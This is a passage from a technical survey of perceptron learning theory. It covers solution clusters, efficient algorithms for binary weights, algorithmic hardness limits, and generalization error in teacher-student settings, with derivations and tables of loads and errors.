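The proof starts by choosing most of the weights arbitrarily. It then sets the remaining weights in successive blocks, each by a majority vote among the patterns that most need correcting. Flipping one of the arbitrary weights and repeating the procedure gives a second solution, and a tree of intermediate solutions connects the two by single flips. One can therefore reverse the arbitrary weights one after another without leaving the cluster. The votes need a number of weights proportional to √α N, so the cluster is nearly as wide as the whole cube only when the load is small.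 The construction guarantees this only for tiny loads, up to one pattern per 10,000 weights at zero margin.

### Where the connected regions disappear

Nobody has proved at what load the wide cluster ends. Abbe and colleagues left this as an open question, along with whether efficient algorithms stop working at the same load.

For the ordinary perceptron at zero margin, the replica calculation of Baldassi and colleagues suggests that the arrangement of solutions changes at a load of about 0.77. Up to that load, the local entropy rises steadily with distance until it joins the curve for typical solutions. At 0.78 part of the local entropy curve violates geometric bounds, and at 0.79 the curve has a gap. They speculated that the dense cores belong to one huge connected structure below 0.77, and that above it this structure breaks up but the cores survive, separated from one another, up to capacity.

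A 2016 follow-up dropped the requirement that the reference vector be a solution. This gives a stricter test, because if no vector has exponentially many solutions at some distance, then no solution does. Stojnic (2025), in *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons*, studied this version without replicas and found that the local entropy breaks down between 0.77 and 0.78, in agreement with the replica result. The method compares the random inputs with simpler Gaussian variables at successive levels of approximation. Stojnic obtained this range by solving the second-level equations numerically, assuming that the framework's conditions hold.

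Stojnic (2025) then applied a related method to the capacity problem itself in *Binary perceptron computational gap*. The second level gives 0.8331, the known capacity, but at higher levels the parameters lose their natural ordering and the estimate falls, reaching 0.7764 at the fifth. Stojnic interprets this lower value as the limit for efficient algorithms. The main support for this interpretation is that 0.7764 lies in the range where the local entropy breaks down, but no proof connects the two.

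Solutions at every distance from a reference vector do not guarantee a path between them. For the symmetric perceptron, *Finding the right path* (2025) therefore looked for paths of solutions that lead away from an unusually robust one. Barbier (2026), in *When low-loss paths make a binary neuron trainable*, counted long chains in which each solution is very close to the next, and located the load at which the equations for such chains no longer have a solution:

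| Bound κ on the weighted sum | Load where connected chains vanish | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.82 |
| 1.25 | 1.33 | 2.92 |

The capacities come from the proved formula, but the loads for the chains are numerical estimates from a non-rigorous annealed calculation. Barbier found that solutions on these chains keep their weighted sums well away from the limits ±κ, especially in the middle of a chain, where a solution needs neighbours on both sides. The √N argument therefore doesn't rule out these chains, just as it doesn't rule out connected solutions with large margins. The estimates also depend on which chains one counts. At κ = 1, an earlier calculation gave a limit of about 0.74 for reaching them, but it allowed only chains without memory, where each step depends only on the previous solution. Barbier weighted the chains in only one way and left open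 whether other weightings would reveal further connected regions.

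## Can an efficient algorithm find a solution?

An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of N. Checking every weight vector always works but is not efficient, since a binary perceptron with 100 weights has about 10^30 of them. With continuous weights, efficient algorithms find a solution at every load below the capacity of 2. With binary weights, solutions exist up to a load of 0.833, but efficient algorithms are proven to find them only up to 0.327. Numerical calculations extend this to 0.60 and simulations to about 0.74. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can find solutions at loads between there and 0.833.

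The continuous problem is easy because its conditions are linear. At zero margin, one can drop the length condition and require y(w·ξ) ≥ 1 for every pattern. Linear programming solves this system in polynomial time. Rosenblatt's rule, which adds yξ to the weights at each correction, also works. It needs at most about N/κ² corrections by a classical result, where κ is the largest margin that any unit achieves on the training set. At a load of 0.52 this margin is 1, so about N corrections are enough. As the load approaches 2, the margin approaches zero and the rule can become very slow.

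Neither method carries over directly to binary weights, because Rosenblatt's rule needs to change weights by small amounts and a linear program usually returns fractional weights. Baldassi and Braunstein (2015), in *A Max-Sum algorithm for training discrete neural networks*, point out that the binary problem is NP-complete. An efficient algorithm that worked for every training set would also give an efficient way to solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. But NP-completeness concerns the worst training sets, which may look nothing like random ones, and at low loads random patterns are easy to learn.

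For random patterns at zero margin, the evidence is as follows:

| Load | Method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | majority votes in several stages | proof |
| 0.1 | one linear program, then a random walk | proof |
| 0.327 | choosing the weights one at a time | computer-assisted proof |
| 0.60 | a sequence of linear programs | numerical evaluation of a proved recursion |
| 0.74 | message passing with reinforcement | simulations with up to a million weights |
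| 0.833 | none, because solutions end here | computer-assisted proof |

Kim and Roche proved the first result in 1998, and Li, Schramm and Zhou proved the second in 2025.

### Choosing the weights one at a time

An online algorithm reads the first component of every input and fixes the first weight, then does the same for the second component and weight, and so on, without ever revising a weight. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, proved that such algorithms stop working at an exact load, and that this load lies between 0.32747 and 0.36664 at zero margin. Above this threshold, no online algorithm succeeds with probability tending to one, even with unlimited computing time. Their algorithm does so below the threshold, in a number of steps proportional to the size of the training set.

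The limit arises because the algorithm can choose only one sign for each new component, and that sign applies to all P patterns. If each input is multiplied by its label, every pattern needs a positive weighted sum, and each new component adds a small random term to the stability of every pattern. The algorithm can choose the sign to help the patterns that are furthest behind, but a single sign cannot help all of them. Jo and Lee showed that the average change in the stabilities, as a vector with one entry per pattern, has length at most √(2/(πN)), whatever rule the algorithm follows. The factor √(2/π) is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable.

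For large N, the stability of one pattern behaves like a Brownian motion plus a push u_t, with time t running from 0 to 1 as the algorithm fixes the weights. At every moment, the mean square of u_t over the patterns can be at most 2/(πα). Let E(κ) be the smallest limit on this mean square that still allows every path to end at or above κ. The online threshold is then

α_on(κ) = 2/(π E(κ)).

Jo and Lee proved that E(0) lies between 1.736 and 1.944, which gives the two bounds on the load.

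Most of this mean square push is needed because the future of each Brownian path is unknown. If one knew in advance where each path would end without any push, one could push only the patterns that would fall short, each at a constant rate equal to its final shortfall. The required mean square would then be f(κ), which appears in Gardner's capacity formula and equals 1/2 at zero margin. The resulting load at zero margin would be 4/π, the same impossible value that the replica-symmetric calculation gives for the capacity of binary weights.

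Steering a typical pattern to the correct side is not enough to reach the online threshold, because all P patterns must end there. Jo and Lee's algorithm therefore reserves a final block of weights to correct the patterns that are not yet on that side.

The gap between the online threshold and the capacity also depends strongly on the margin κ. For large positive κ, both are close to 2/(πκ²). For large negative κ, the capacity is larger by a factor of order κ².

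### Solving one linear program after another

Zhang and Li (2026), in *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*, analysed an algorithm that reads the whole training set before it fixes any weight:

1. Allow each weight to take any value from −1 to 1, and require every pattern to have a stability well above the target margin.
2. Draw a random direction and use a linear program to find the permitted weight vector that lies farthest in this direction.
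3. Permanently fix every weight that has reached exactly +1 or −1.
4. Lower the required stability slightly and repeat with a new random direction, moving only the weights that are still free.

A linear program of this kind has its optimum at a corner of the permitted region, which explains why many weights reach ±1. In N dimensions, N conditions hold with equality at a corner. At most αN of these can come from patterns exactly at the margin, so at least (1−α)N weights must be at ±1. At a load of 0.60, the first round therefore fixes at least 40% of the weights, and the theory predicts 54.3%. About three quarters of the patterns then sit exactly at the margin. Lowering the margin gives them slack, so the free weights can move again.

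When few free weights remain, a random walk devised by Lovett and Meka rounds them to ±1. Rounding a fraction q of the weights lowers the stabilities by an amount of order √(q ln(1/q)), so the linear programs must end with enough margin to cover this loss.

Li, Schramm and Zhou had analysed only the first round. In later rounds, the fixed weights depend on the training set, so the next linear program can't be analysed as if its patterns were independent and random. Zhang and Li calculated the distribution of the patterns conditional on the earlier rounds, and proved that it remains close enough to Gaussian for the same techniques to work. This gives an exact recursion for the share of fixed weights and the distribution of stabilities after any fixed number of rounds. It holds for Gaussian inputs, ±1 inputs and other inputs with similarly light tails.

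At a load of 0.60, Zhang and Li evaluated the recursion numerically while lowering the margin from 0.589 to 0.035 over 119 rounds. By then, only about one weight in a million was still free, and rounding would use at most 0.028 of the remaining margin. Three runs stopped at the same round. The runs used random samples to represent the distributions, without guaranteed error bounds, so the result is strong numerical evidence but not a proof. Zhang and Li chose the load of 0.60, and the method may work at higher loads.

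Zhang and Li also ran the linear programs on three training sets with 1,024 weights and 614 patterns. For one set, the first program had no solution, which is not surprising because the starting margin was only 0.2% below the theoretical limit for large N. For the other two, all the weights reached ±1 within 120 rounds, but taking the signs of the unfinished weights had already given a solution after 44 and 40 rounds.

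### Passing messages between weights and patterns

In simulations, methods based on belief propagation find solutions at higher loads. Belief propagation estimates the average of each weight over all solutions. In *Learning by message-passing in networks of discrete synapses* (2006), Braunstein and Zecchina turned these estimates into a method for finding a single solution. In their capacity proof, Ding and Sun used a related algorithm to locate the centre of the solutions.

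For each weight i and pattern a, their method stores an estimate of weight i's average over the vectors that satisfy every pattern except a. Leaving out pattern a keeps its influence from feeding back on itself. In each round, the method first calculates how strongly each pattern biases each weight toward +1 or −1, given the current estimates for the other weights. It then adds up these biases over the patterns, again leaving out one pattern at a time, to get each weight's local field h_i, and takes tanh(h_i) as the new average.

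These averages give a good estimate of the entropy of solutions, but they do not directly give a solution, because many weights are +1 in some solutions and −1 in others. Braunstein and Zecchina therefore added reinforcement. In each round, the algorithm adds each local field's previous value to its new one, with a probability that rises from 0 to 1 over the rounds. A weight that leans slightly towards +1 then leans further that way, until all the fields are large and their signs give a weight vector.

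Braunstein and Zecchina measured success rates on 20 training sets for a perceptron with 10,001 weights and ran other experiments with up to a million weights. The running time grew roughly as N² log N, only a little faster than the size of the training set. Baldassi and Braunstein estimated from simulations with up to a million weights that reinforced belief propagation succeeds up to a load of about 0.74. Their own variant, which replaces averages with maxima, stores about as much but needs more rounds as N grows.

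A much simpler rule gets nearly as far. Baldassi, Braunstein and colleagues (2007), in *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses*, gave each weight a hidden odd whole number whose sign determines the weight. For ±1 inputs and odd N, the rule presents one pattern at a time and looks at the label times the weighted sum:

- If the result is negative, every hidden number moves by 2 in the direction that would help this pattern.
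- If the result is exactly 1, then with a probability of about 0.3, the hidden numbers of the weights that already help this pattern move 2 further from zero.
- If the result is 3 or more, nothing changes.

The middle case only makes some weights harder to flip later, without changing any of them. The rule reached a load of about 0.65 with this case included, but without it the running time grew exponentially with N at every load that Baldassi and colleagues tested. The middle case covers exactly the patterns that could become misclassified if a single weight flipped. These patterns are also the reason typical solutions are isolated, so the rule may work by steering the search towards solutions with fewer of them.

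Applying the middle case every time lowers the limit to about 0.3 patterns per weight but speeds up learning. In one example, a unit with 128,001 weights learned 38,400 patterns after each was presented about 35 times.

In a 2015 paper on dense regions, Baldassi and colleagues listed four heuristics, including this rule, with limits between about 0.69 and 0.75. Such limits depend on how long the algorithms run. The 2007 simulations, for example, usually stopped after 10,000 presentations per pattern. These figures also don't show whether the same loads remain reachable as N goes to infinity.

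### Which solutions algorithms can find

Nearly all solutions are isolated, yet these algorithms succeed. Two results from 2026 support the explanation that they find rare, non-isolated solutions instead.

*Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* shows that, at any load and margin, a stable algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.842. An algorithm is stable if the share of output weights changed by slight random noise in all the inputs goes to zero as N grows. The multistage majority algorithm of Kim and Roche is stable, and so are algorithms that compute their output with polynomials of degree well below N/log N.

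To see why, suppose that a stable algorithm almost always found an isolated solution. Its outputs before and after the perturbation would be close together, and both would be isolated. The perturbed training set would then almost certainly have exactly one solution near the original output. But the proof shows that the number of solutions there cannot be so predictable.

This bound still allows a stable algorithm that finds isolated solutions 80% of the time. Running such an algorithm repeatedly would not obviously help, because there is no known efficient way to check that a solution is isolated.

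Li and Schoenbach (2026) proved in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* that the probability of an online algorithm finding an isolated solution goes to zero. Just before the algorithm chooses its last few weights, it can still reach at most one isolated solution, since two solutions that differ only in those weights would be too close together to be isolated. The algorithm must therefore get every remaining sign right without seeing the later components, and they show that this almost never works. The theorem holds even with unlimited computing time, and for a much weaker form of isolation in which the nearest other solution need only be slightly more than (log N)^4 flips away.

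Neither theorem limits the load at which an algorithm can succeed, because non-isolated solutions may exist up to capacity. Iterated linear programming isn't an online method, and it may not be stable, since a small change in the patterns can make the optimum jump to a different corner.

### Limits on the load

Proofs that a class of algorithms fails above some load most commonly use the overlap gap property. In its simplest form, this property means that two solutions can have a high or low overlap but nothing in between, even if they belong to two slightly different training sets. To show that a stable algorithm fails, we gradually replace a training set with an independent one and run the algorithm at each stage. Its output changes only a little at each stage but ends up far from the first solution. Its overlap with that solution would therefore have to pass through the forbidden range,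 so the algorithm must fail at some stage.

Versions of the overlap-gap argument that compare many solutions at once rule out stable and online algorithms for the symmetric perceptron above certain loads, but they don't rule out every efficient algorithm. The shortest-path problem on random graphs also has an overlap gap, yet standard methods solve it quickly.

Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, found an exact limit for Lipschitz algorithms. An algorithm is Lipschitz if any change in the training set changes its output by at most a constant times as much, with the same constant for all N. This class includes many gradient methods, approximate message passing, and Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient steps.

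Their analysis starts from pure noise, gradually reveals the whole training set, and follows the algorithm's expected output. As in the online problem, the stability of a pattern follows a random path that the algorithm can steer only by a limited total amount. But a Lipschitz algorithm can also control the size of the random steps, and a second random path describes how each weight reaches +1 or −1. The best way to steer both paths determines which distributions of stabilities the algorithm can produce.

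Nobody has yet calculated the resulting limit for the binary perceptron at zero margin, but Li and Schoenbach expect it to be higher than the online threshold. The limit would not apply to iterated linear programming, which is not Lipschitz, or to online algorithms in general.

The only estimates of the highest load at which any efficient algorithm can find a solution are non-rigorous. Stojnic's value of 0.7764 for the ordinary perceptron is slightly above the loads that the best heuristics reach. For the symmetric perceptron with κ = 1, *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (Stojnic, 2026) estimates a limit of about 1.60, below the capacity of 1.816, and reports an algorithm that comes close to that limit. These results are hard to reconcile with Barbier's estimate that connected chains of solutions vanish at a load of 0.98. Either efficient algorithms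 do not need those chains, or the simulated units are too small to show the difficulty.

### Evidence from lattice problems

For the symmetric perceptron at low loads, there is also evidence that no efficient algorithm can find solutions at some values of κ where they exist. The capacity formula shows that solutions exist for κ down to about 1.25 × 2^(−1/α), but the best known algorithms need κ to be of order √α. At a load of α = 0.1, these values are about 0.001 and 0.3.

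In *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (2025), Vafa and Vaikuntanathan linked this gap to lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and finding even an approximately shortest nonzero vector in one appears to be hard in high dimensions. They proved that an efficient algorithm that did substantially better than √α on random patterns could be used to find such vectors in every lattice. The link is plausible because ±1 weights that make all the weighted sums nearly cancel give a short whole-number combination of the input columns.

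Unlike the lattice result, NP-completeness doesn't guarantee that the problem is hard for random patterns. But the lattice result concerns how κ scales as the load goes to zero, so it doesn't give a threshold at a fixed load. It also assumes that lattice problems are hard.

Two developments in 2026 bear on that assumption. In August, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) announced a method that would find approximately shortest vectors in general lattices. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry responded with a theorem against the approach and know of no way around it. They have not withdrawn the theorem since Simon posted a revised version in October. In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices. This does not contradict Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's assumption, which concerns lattices in general. Even a quantum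 algorithm for all lattices would leave open whether ordinary computers can solve the problem efficiently.

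## How fast does the error fall when the weights are continuous?

When a teacher labels the patterns, the error of a large continuous perceptron eventually falls in inverse proportion to the load α. A student picked at random from the solutions has an error of about 0.625/α at large loads, so it needs about 62 patterns per weight to reach 1% error. The best possible learner needs 44. Hebb's rule, which adds the products of input and label, needs about 1,600 because its error falls only as 1/√α.

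### Two weights

With two weights, the possible directions of the weight vector form a circle. Each pattern excludes half of the circle, and after P patterns an arc containing the teacher remains. For Gaussian inputs, the arc's mean length is 2π/(P+1).

The teacher is equally likely to be anywhere on this arc. If the student is also a random point on the arc, it and the teacher are on average a third of the arc apart. Dividing this angle by π gives a mean error of 2/(3(P+1)). A student at the midpoint is on average only a quarter of the arc away from the teacher, so its mean error is 1/(2(P+1)). After nine patterns, these errors are 6.7% and 5%.

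Picking a random solution is called Gibbs learning. It is rarely a sensible way to train a perceptron, but its error measures how good a typical solution is.

### Volume against survival

For N weights, the simplest estimate comes from the mean volume of solutions at each error. The weight vectors at angle θ from the teacher form a smaller sphere whose radius is sin θ times that of the full one. They therefore take up a share of roughly (sin θ)^N of the weight space, and their error is ε = θ/π. A student with error ε agrees with the teacher on a random pattern with probability 1−ε, so it survives all P patterns with probability (1−ε)^P. The mean volume of solutions with error ε is then about

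exp{N [ln sin(πε) + α ln(1−ε)]}.

The first term favours large errors, since most weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to the teacher, and the second favours small ones. Physicists describe this as a trade-off between entropy, the logarithm of the available volume, and energy, here the penalty −α ln(1−ε) for requiring the weights to fit the patterns. At a load of 10, the expression in brackets is −6.93 for an error of 0.5, −2.22 for an error of 0.089 and −2.67 for an error of 0.03. N multiplies these differences, so for a large unit nearly all of the mean volume is close to an error of 0.089.

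The maximum satisfies

π cot(πε) = α/(1−ε).

For small ε the left side is about 1/ε and the right side is about α, so ε ≈ 1/α. The error never reaches zero at a finite load, because ln sin(πε) falls to −∞ as ε goes to zero. With binary weights the corresponding term stays finite, so the error can drop suddenly to zero.

This is an annealed estimate, and it overestimates the error. Training sets that leave a large volume of solutions dominate the mean, and their solutions tend to lie further from the teacher. In the two-weight example, the same calculation counts each training set in proportion to the length of its arc, which gives an error of 1/(P+2), or 9.1% after nine patterns instead of the correct 6.7%.

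### The teacher as one more solution

The quenched calculation follows the same steps as for random labels, but adds the teacher to the n copies of the student. After averaging over inputs, the result depends on the overlap q between two students, as before, and on the overlap R between a student and the teacher. Under replica symmetry, R is the same for every student.

Lucibello and Malatesta show why these two overlaps must be equal. Suppose the teacher is drawn uniformly at random from the sphere and then used to label the patterns. Given the inputs and labels, the teacher is equally likely to be any of the solutions, and a Gibbs student is by definition a random solution too. Any average over a pair of students therefore equals the same average over a student and the teacher. This equality, which physicists call the Nishimori condition, gives R = q when applied to the overlap.

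On average, two independent Gibbs students disagree with each other as often as each disagrees with the teacher, so comparing them on unlabelled inputs would reveal their error rate.

The identity holds only if the student's assumptions match how the data were generated. It fails for random labels, where R = 0 but two solutions still have an overlap of 0.59 at a load of 1. For Gaussian inputs, the error doesn't depend on the choice of teacher, so it is the same even if the teacher's weights are all ±1. A student that used this constraint could do much better.

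The identity also changes how much volume each pattern removes. Suppose that a new pattern splits the solutions into fractions p and 1−p. A random label keeps either part with probability 1/2, but a teacher that is itself a random solution lies in the part of size p with probability p. The average logarithm of the remaining fraction is therefore

p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)

instead of ½ ln p + ½ ln(1−p). For a split of 90 to 10, this is −0.33 instead of −1.20. As in the storage problem, p equals H(u) with u = √(R/(1−R)) x, where x is a standard normal variable and H is the Gaussian upper tail. The entropy of solutions is

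φ = max over R of { ½ ln(1−R) + ½ R + 2α ∫ Dx H(u) ln H(u) }.

At a load of 1 it is −0.60, compared with −0.86 for random labels. The volume stays positive at every load, because a small enough change to the teacher's weights changes none of the training labels.

Setting the derivative with respect to R to zero, integrating by parts and rescaling x gives the equation for Gibbs learning:

R/√(1−R) = (α/π) ∫ Dx e^(−Rx²/2) / H(√R x).

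At large loads R approaches 1. The left side is then about 1/√(1−R), and the integral approaches the constant

∫ Dx e^(−x²/2) / H(x) ≈ 2.264.

Hence √(1−R) ≈ π/(2.264 α). Close to R = 1 the error is √(2(1−R))/π, so

ε ≈ √2/(2.264 α) ≈ 0.625/α.

The error falls as 1/α because informative patterns become rarer as the error shrinks. A new pattern carries much information only if the remaining solutions disagree about it, which happens with a probability proportional to ε. Such a pattern lowers the error by a fraction of order 1/N, so each new pattern lowers it by an amount of order ε²/N on average. This rate makes ε proportional to N/P, or 1/α.

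### Why voting reduces the error by a factor of √2

The best possible prediction for a new input is the label that most solutions give it, because every solution is equally likely to be the teacher. This rule is called Bayes-optimal voting.

For large N, a single perceptron can reproduce this vote. As in Mézard's cavity argument, the stabilities of the solutions on a new input are Gaussian-distributed around the stability of their centre of mass. More than half of the solutions therefore fall on the same side as the centre, so the vote equals the centre's output. Horner and Kühn's statement that a simple perceptron cannot implement the Bayes classifier is right for the exact vote at finite N, but the difference disappears as N grows.

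The centre has squared length qN and inner product RN with the teacher. Its normalised overlap with the teacher is therefore R/√q, which gives the formula in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026),

ε_Bayes = arccos(R/√q)/π.

With R = q, the overlap is √R. At large loads, 1−√R is about half of 1−R, so the error is about 0.442/α, which is smaller than that of Gibbs learning by a factor of √2.

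The same factor follows from geometry. In a space of many dimensions, two random solutions lie at nearly the same distance from the centre of the solution set, in nearly perpendicular directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance between them is √2 times their distance from the centre. The teacher is one of these random solutions, so a typical student is √2 times as far from it as the centre is. With only two weights, the factor is 4/3.

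The centre of a set with many dimensions is hard to compute, so Ruján, in *Playing Billiard in Version Space*, estimated it by following a ball that bounces inside the solution set. If a long trajectory covers the set evenly, the average of its collision points is close to the centre of mass. With 100 weights, the errors in ten independent trials agreed with the Bayes curve. Ruján knew of no general theorem that such trajectories cover a convex polyhedron evenly, so this agreement is the main evidence that the method works.

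### Other ways to choose a student

Maximum-margin learning picks the solution with the largest minimum stability. If all patterns have the same length, this solution is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the solution set in weight space. It predicts nearly as well as the centre of mass, though the two generally differ.

Hebb's rule does not look for a solution at all. It sets the weights to the sum of yξ over the training patterns. Horner and Kühn calculate its error by splitting this sum into a part along the teacher and a part perpendicular to it. Each pattern adds a positive amount along the teacher, √(2/π) on average, so this part grows as P√(2/π). The perpendicular contributions point in random directions and form a random walk of P steps, each about √N long, which reaches a distance of about √(PN). The ratio of the two lengths is the tangent of the angle between student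 and teacher, which gives

ε_Hebb = (1/π) arctan √(π/(2α)).

At large loads this is about 0.40/√α. Solving the equations for the various rules gives these errors:

| Method | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 20 | Large α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed estimate for a random solution | 0.354 | 0.271 | 0.155 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 1/α |
| Gibbs learning | 0.338 | 0.240 | 0.118 | 0.062 | 0.031 | 0.625/α |
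| Maximum margin | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.094 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.50/α |
| Bayes-optimal voting | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 0.442/α |
| Hebb's rule | 0.286 | 0.231 | 0.163 | 0.120 | 0.087 | 0.40/√α |

Hebb's rule predicts better than a random solution up to a load slightly above 2, even though it misclassifies some of the training patterns and a random solution classifies them all correctly. At very small loads, Hebb's rule has an overlap with the teacher of about √(2α/π), the same as the Bayes-optimal student, whereas a random solution has an overlap of only 2α/π.

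At large loads Hebb's rule falls behind because it gives every pattern the same influence. Patterns far from the teacher's dividing plane give little information about exactly where it lies, but they still add to the random walk. *Finite size scaling of the bayesian perceptron* (Buhot, Torres Moreno and Gordon, 1997) found that the most informative patterns lie in a narrow window around the student's plane, whose width is proportional to 1/α.

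Horner and Kühn quote 0.57 as the constant for maximum margin, but Buhot and colleagues give 0.5005. The lower figure is better supported because it matches the numerical solution at a load of 20, and a separate calculation from 2020 also gives 0.500.

Buhot and colleagues also compared where the two best students lie in the solution set. At large loads, every pattern is at least 1.004/α from the maximum-margin student's plane. Some patterns are much closer to the Bayes-optimal student's plane, so this student lies near the boundary of the solution set even though it is the centre of mass. The set must therefore be far from round. The teacher typically lies even closer to the boundary, with about 0.8N patterns closer to its plane than the maximum-margin distance, so a large margin does not indicate that a student resembles the teacher.

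### Simulations

To test the Bayes curve, Buhot and colleagues needed a practical way to find the optimal student. They looked for a cost function, summed over the training patterns, whose minimum has the largest possible overlap with the teacher. Each pattern's term goes to infinity as the pattern's stability approaches zero, so gradient descent has to start from a solution and then stays inside the solution set.

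They trained perceptrons on ±1 inputs at seven loads between 1 and 14, with at least seven values of N at each load and between 500 and 20,000 training sets per setting. The mean errors lay on straight lines when plotted against 1/N, and the lines extrapolated to the theoretical values for infinite N. The variance of the error between training sets also shrank in proportion to 1/N, which supports the assumption that nearly all large training sets give the same error.

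Small units did slightly better than the theory predicts. This may be because the length of the weight vector has no effect, which leaves only N−1 free parameters. Replacing N with N−1 in 0.442N/P lowers the error by a constant divided by P, the form of correction that Buhot and colleagues found at large loads. They suggest instead that small units do better because a training set covers a larger share of the 2^N possible inputs when N is small. That explanation is less likely, because the share is only about 0.01% even for 20 weights and 120 patterns, and it shrinks exponentially with N while the correction shrinks only as 1/N.

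Ruján used billiard simulations to compare the centre of mass with the maximum-margin student. The centre of mass predicted better in every trial with 100 weights, but the differences were small relative to the spread between trials.

### The proof of the Bayes-optimal error

The formulas for Gibbs learning and Bayes-optimal voting date from around 1990 and relied on the replica method. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues proved them in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017, final version 2019). Their theorem covers a broad class of models in which each output depends on a weighted sum of random inputs, possibly with noise. The teacher's weights must be independent draws from a distribution that the student knows. Gaussian weights give the continuous perceptron, because their direction is uniform on the sphere and their length does not affect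 the labels.

The proof gradually transforms the perceptron into a simpler problem whose parts can be solved separately, and tracks how the entropy changes. In general this change depends on how much the overlap fluctuates. The Nishimori condition helps control these fluctuations, and a suitable choice of path then gives matching upper and lower bounds on the entropy. No such identity is available for random labels, which is one reason the capacity of binary weights took longer to prove.

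Barbier and colleagues obtain the optimal error from the entropy. They also prove that the overlap between a random solution and the teacher converges to the predicted value at almost every load, which also confirms the Gibbs curve.

Approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that Ding and Sun used in their capacity proof, achieves the optimal error at every load when the weights are Gaussian and N is large. Barbier and colleagues found the same when a fraction of the teacher's weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian.

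### How close ordinary methods come

Message passing uses the exact distribution of the teacher's weights and inputs. Common classification methods do not, yet some are almost as good. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, studied students that minimise

Σ ℓ(yz) + (λ/2) |w|²,

where z is the weighted sum divided by √N. The loss ℓ penalises patterns on the wrong side of the threshold or too close to it, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. They proved a formula for the error for every convex loss, using a Gaussian comparison theorem similar to the one in Stojnic's capacity proof. Simulations with 1,000 weights and 20 training sets per setting agreed with it so closely that the error bars were barely visible.

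Logistic regression uses the loss ln(1 + e^(−yz)). With the best λ at each load, its error exceeded the Bayes-optimal error by about 10^(−5). At a load of 10, where the Bayes-optimal error is 0.044, that is about one extra mistake per 100,000 predictions. The best λ shrinks as the load grows. If λ is held fixed, the error falls more slowly than the optimal rate. If λ goes to zero, the result is the maximum-margin student, whose error is slightly larger than optimal, at 0.500/α. Worst-case bounds predict a much slower decrease.

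The error depends more on the choice of loss than on whether the student can fit the data. Least-squares regression without a penalty reproduces all the training labels at a load of 1, but its error peaks there at 0.5, no better than guessing. The best penalty, λ ≈ 0.571 at every load, removes this peak, but the error still falls only as 0.24/√α because the squared loss also penalises patterns that are far on the correct side of the boundary.

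Logistic regression is slightly suboptimal, so Aubin and colleagues constructed an optimal loss and penalty, which both depend on the load and on the distribution of the teacher's weights. The resulting optimisation problem is not convex, and the gain over tuned logistic regression is too small to matter in practice. Logistic regression's near-optimality depends on the teacher being a perceptron. It did very poorly when the label depended on whether the weighted sum fell inside an interval.

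### Extensions of the calculation

*Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) extends the calculation to more than two labels and proves the formula for the optimal error. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) replaces each input number with a vector that represents a token, such as a word. When these vectors have one dimension, the token perceptron's error formula reduces to that of the ordinary perceptron. Changing the output rule can have a larger effect. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) keeps the weights on the sphere but uses a periodic function to produce the output, and the error drops abruptly at a certain load instead of falling smoothly.

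*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines the teacher-student problem with the storage problem. A teacher labels most of the patterns, and the rest get labels chosen by coin toss. The student does not know which labels are random. As long as the teacher provides some share of the labels, the Bayes-optimal error on the teacher's rule still falls as 1/α.

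The student may also have to reproduce the random labels, which stand for facts to memorise. A continuous perceptron cannot do this at large loads, so Farné and colleagues also studied models with more adjustable weights than inputs. These models can fit every label, but with the penalty on large weights that gives the best predictions, they often fail to reproduce some of the random ones. The same student can achieve the lowest error for its class and reproduce all the random labels only for special choices of model.

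## Why does the error drop suddenly to zero when the weights are binary?

When the teacher and the student both have binary weights, the error of a typical solution falls gradually to about 26% at a load of 1.245 and then drops straight to zero. Above this load, a typical training set has only one binary solution, the teacher. The error skips the values in between because wrong students that closely resemble the teacher disappear at lower loads than those that resemble it less.

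### Counting the wrong students

A student with overlap R has a fraction d = (1−R)/2 of its weights wrong. About e^(N H₂(R)) binary vectors have this overlap with the teacher, where

H₂(R) = −d ln d − (1−d) ln(1−d).

Each of them labels a random pattern correctly with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π. The mean number of students that have overlap R and fit all αN patterns is therefore about e^(N s(R)), with

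s(R) = H₂(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π).

At R = 0.7, H₂ is 0.4227 and the logarithm is −0.2919, so the two terms cancel at a load of 0.4227/0.2919 = 1.448. The same division for other overlaps gives this table:

| Overlap R | Wrong weights | Error | H₂(R) | Load at which the mean number of such students falls below one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 33% | 0.562 | 1.39 |
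| 0.7 | 15% | 25% | 0.423 | 1.448 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 14% | 0.199 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.031 | 0.68 |
| 0.999 | 0.05% | 1.4% | 0.004 | 0.30 |

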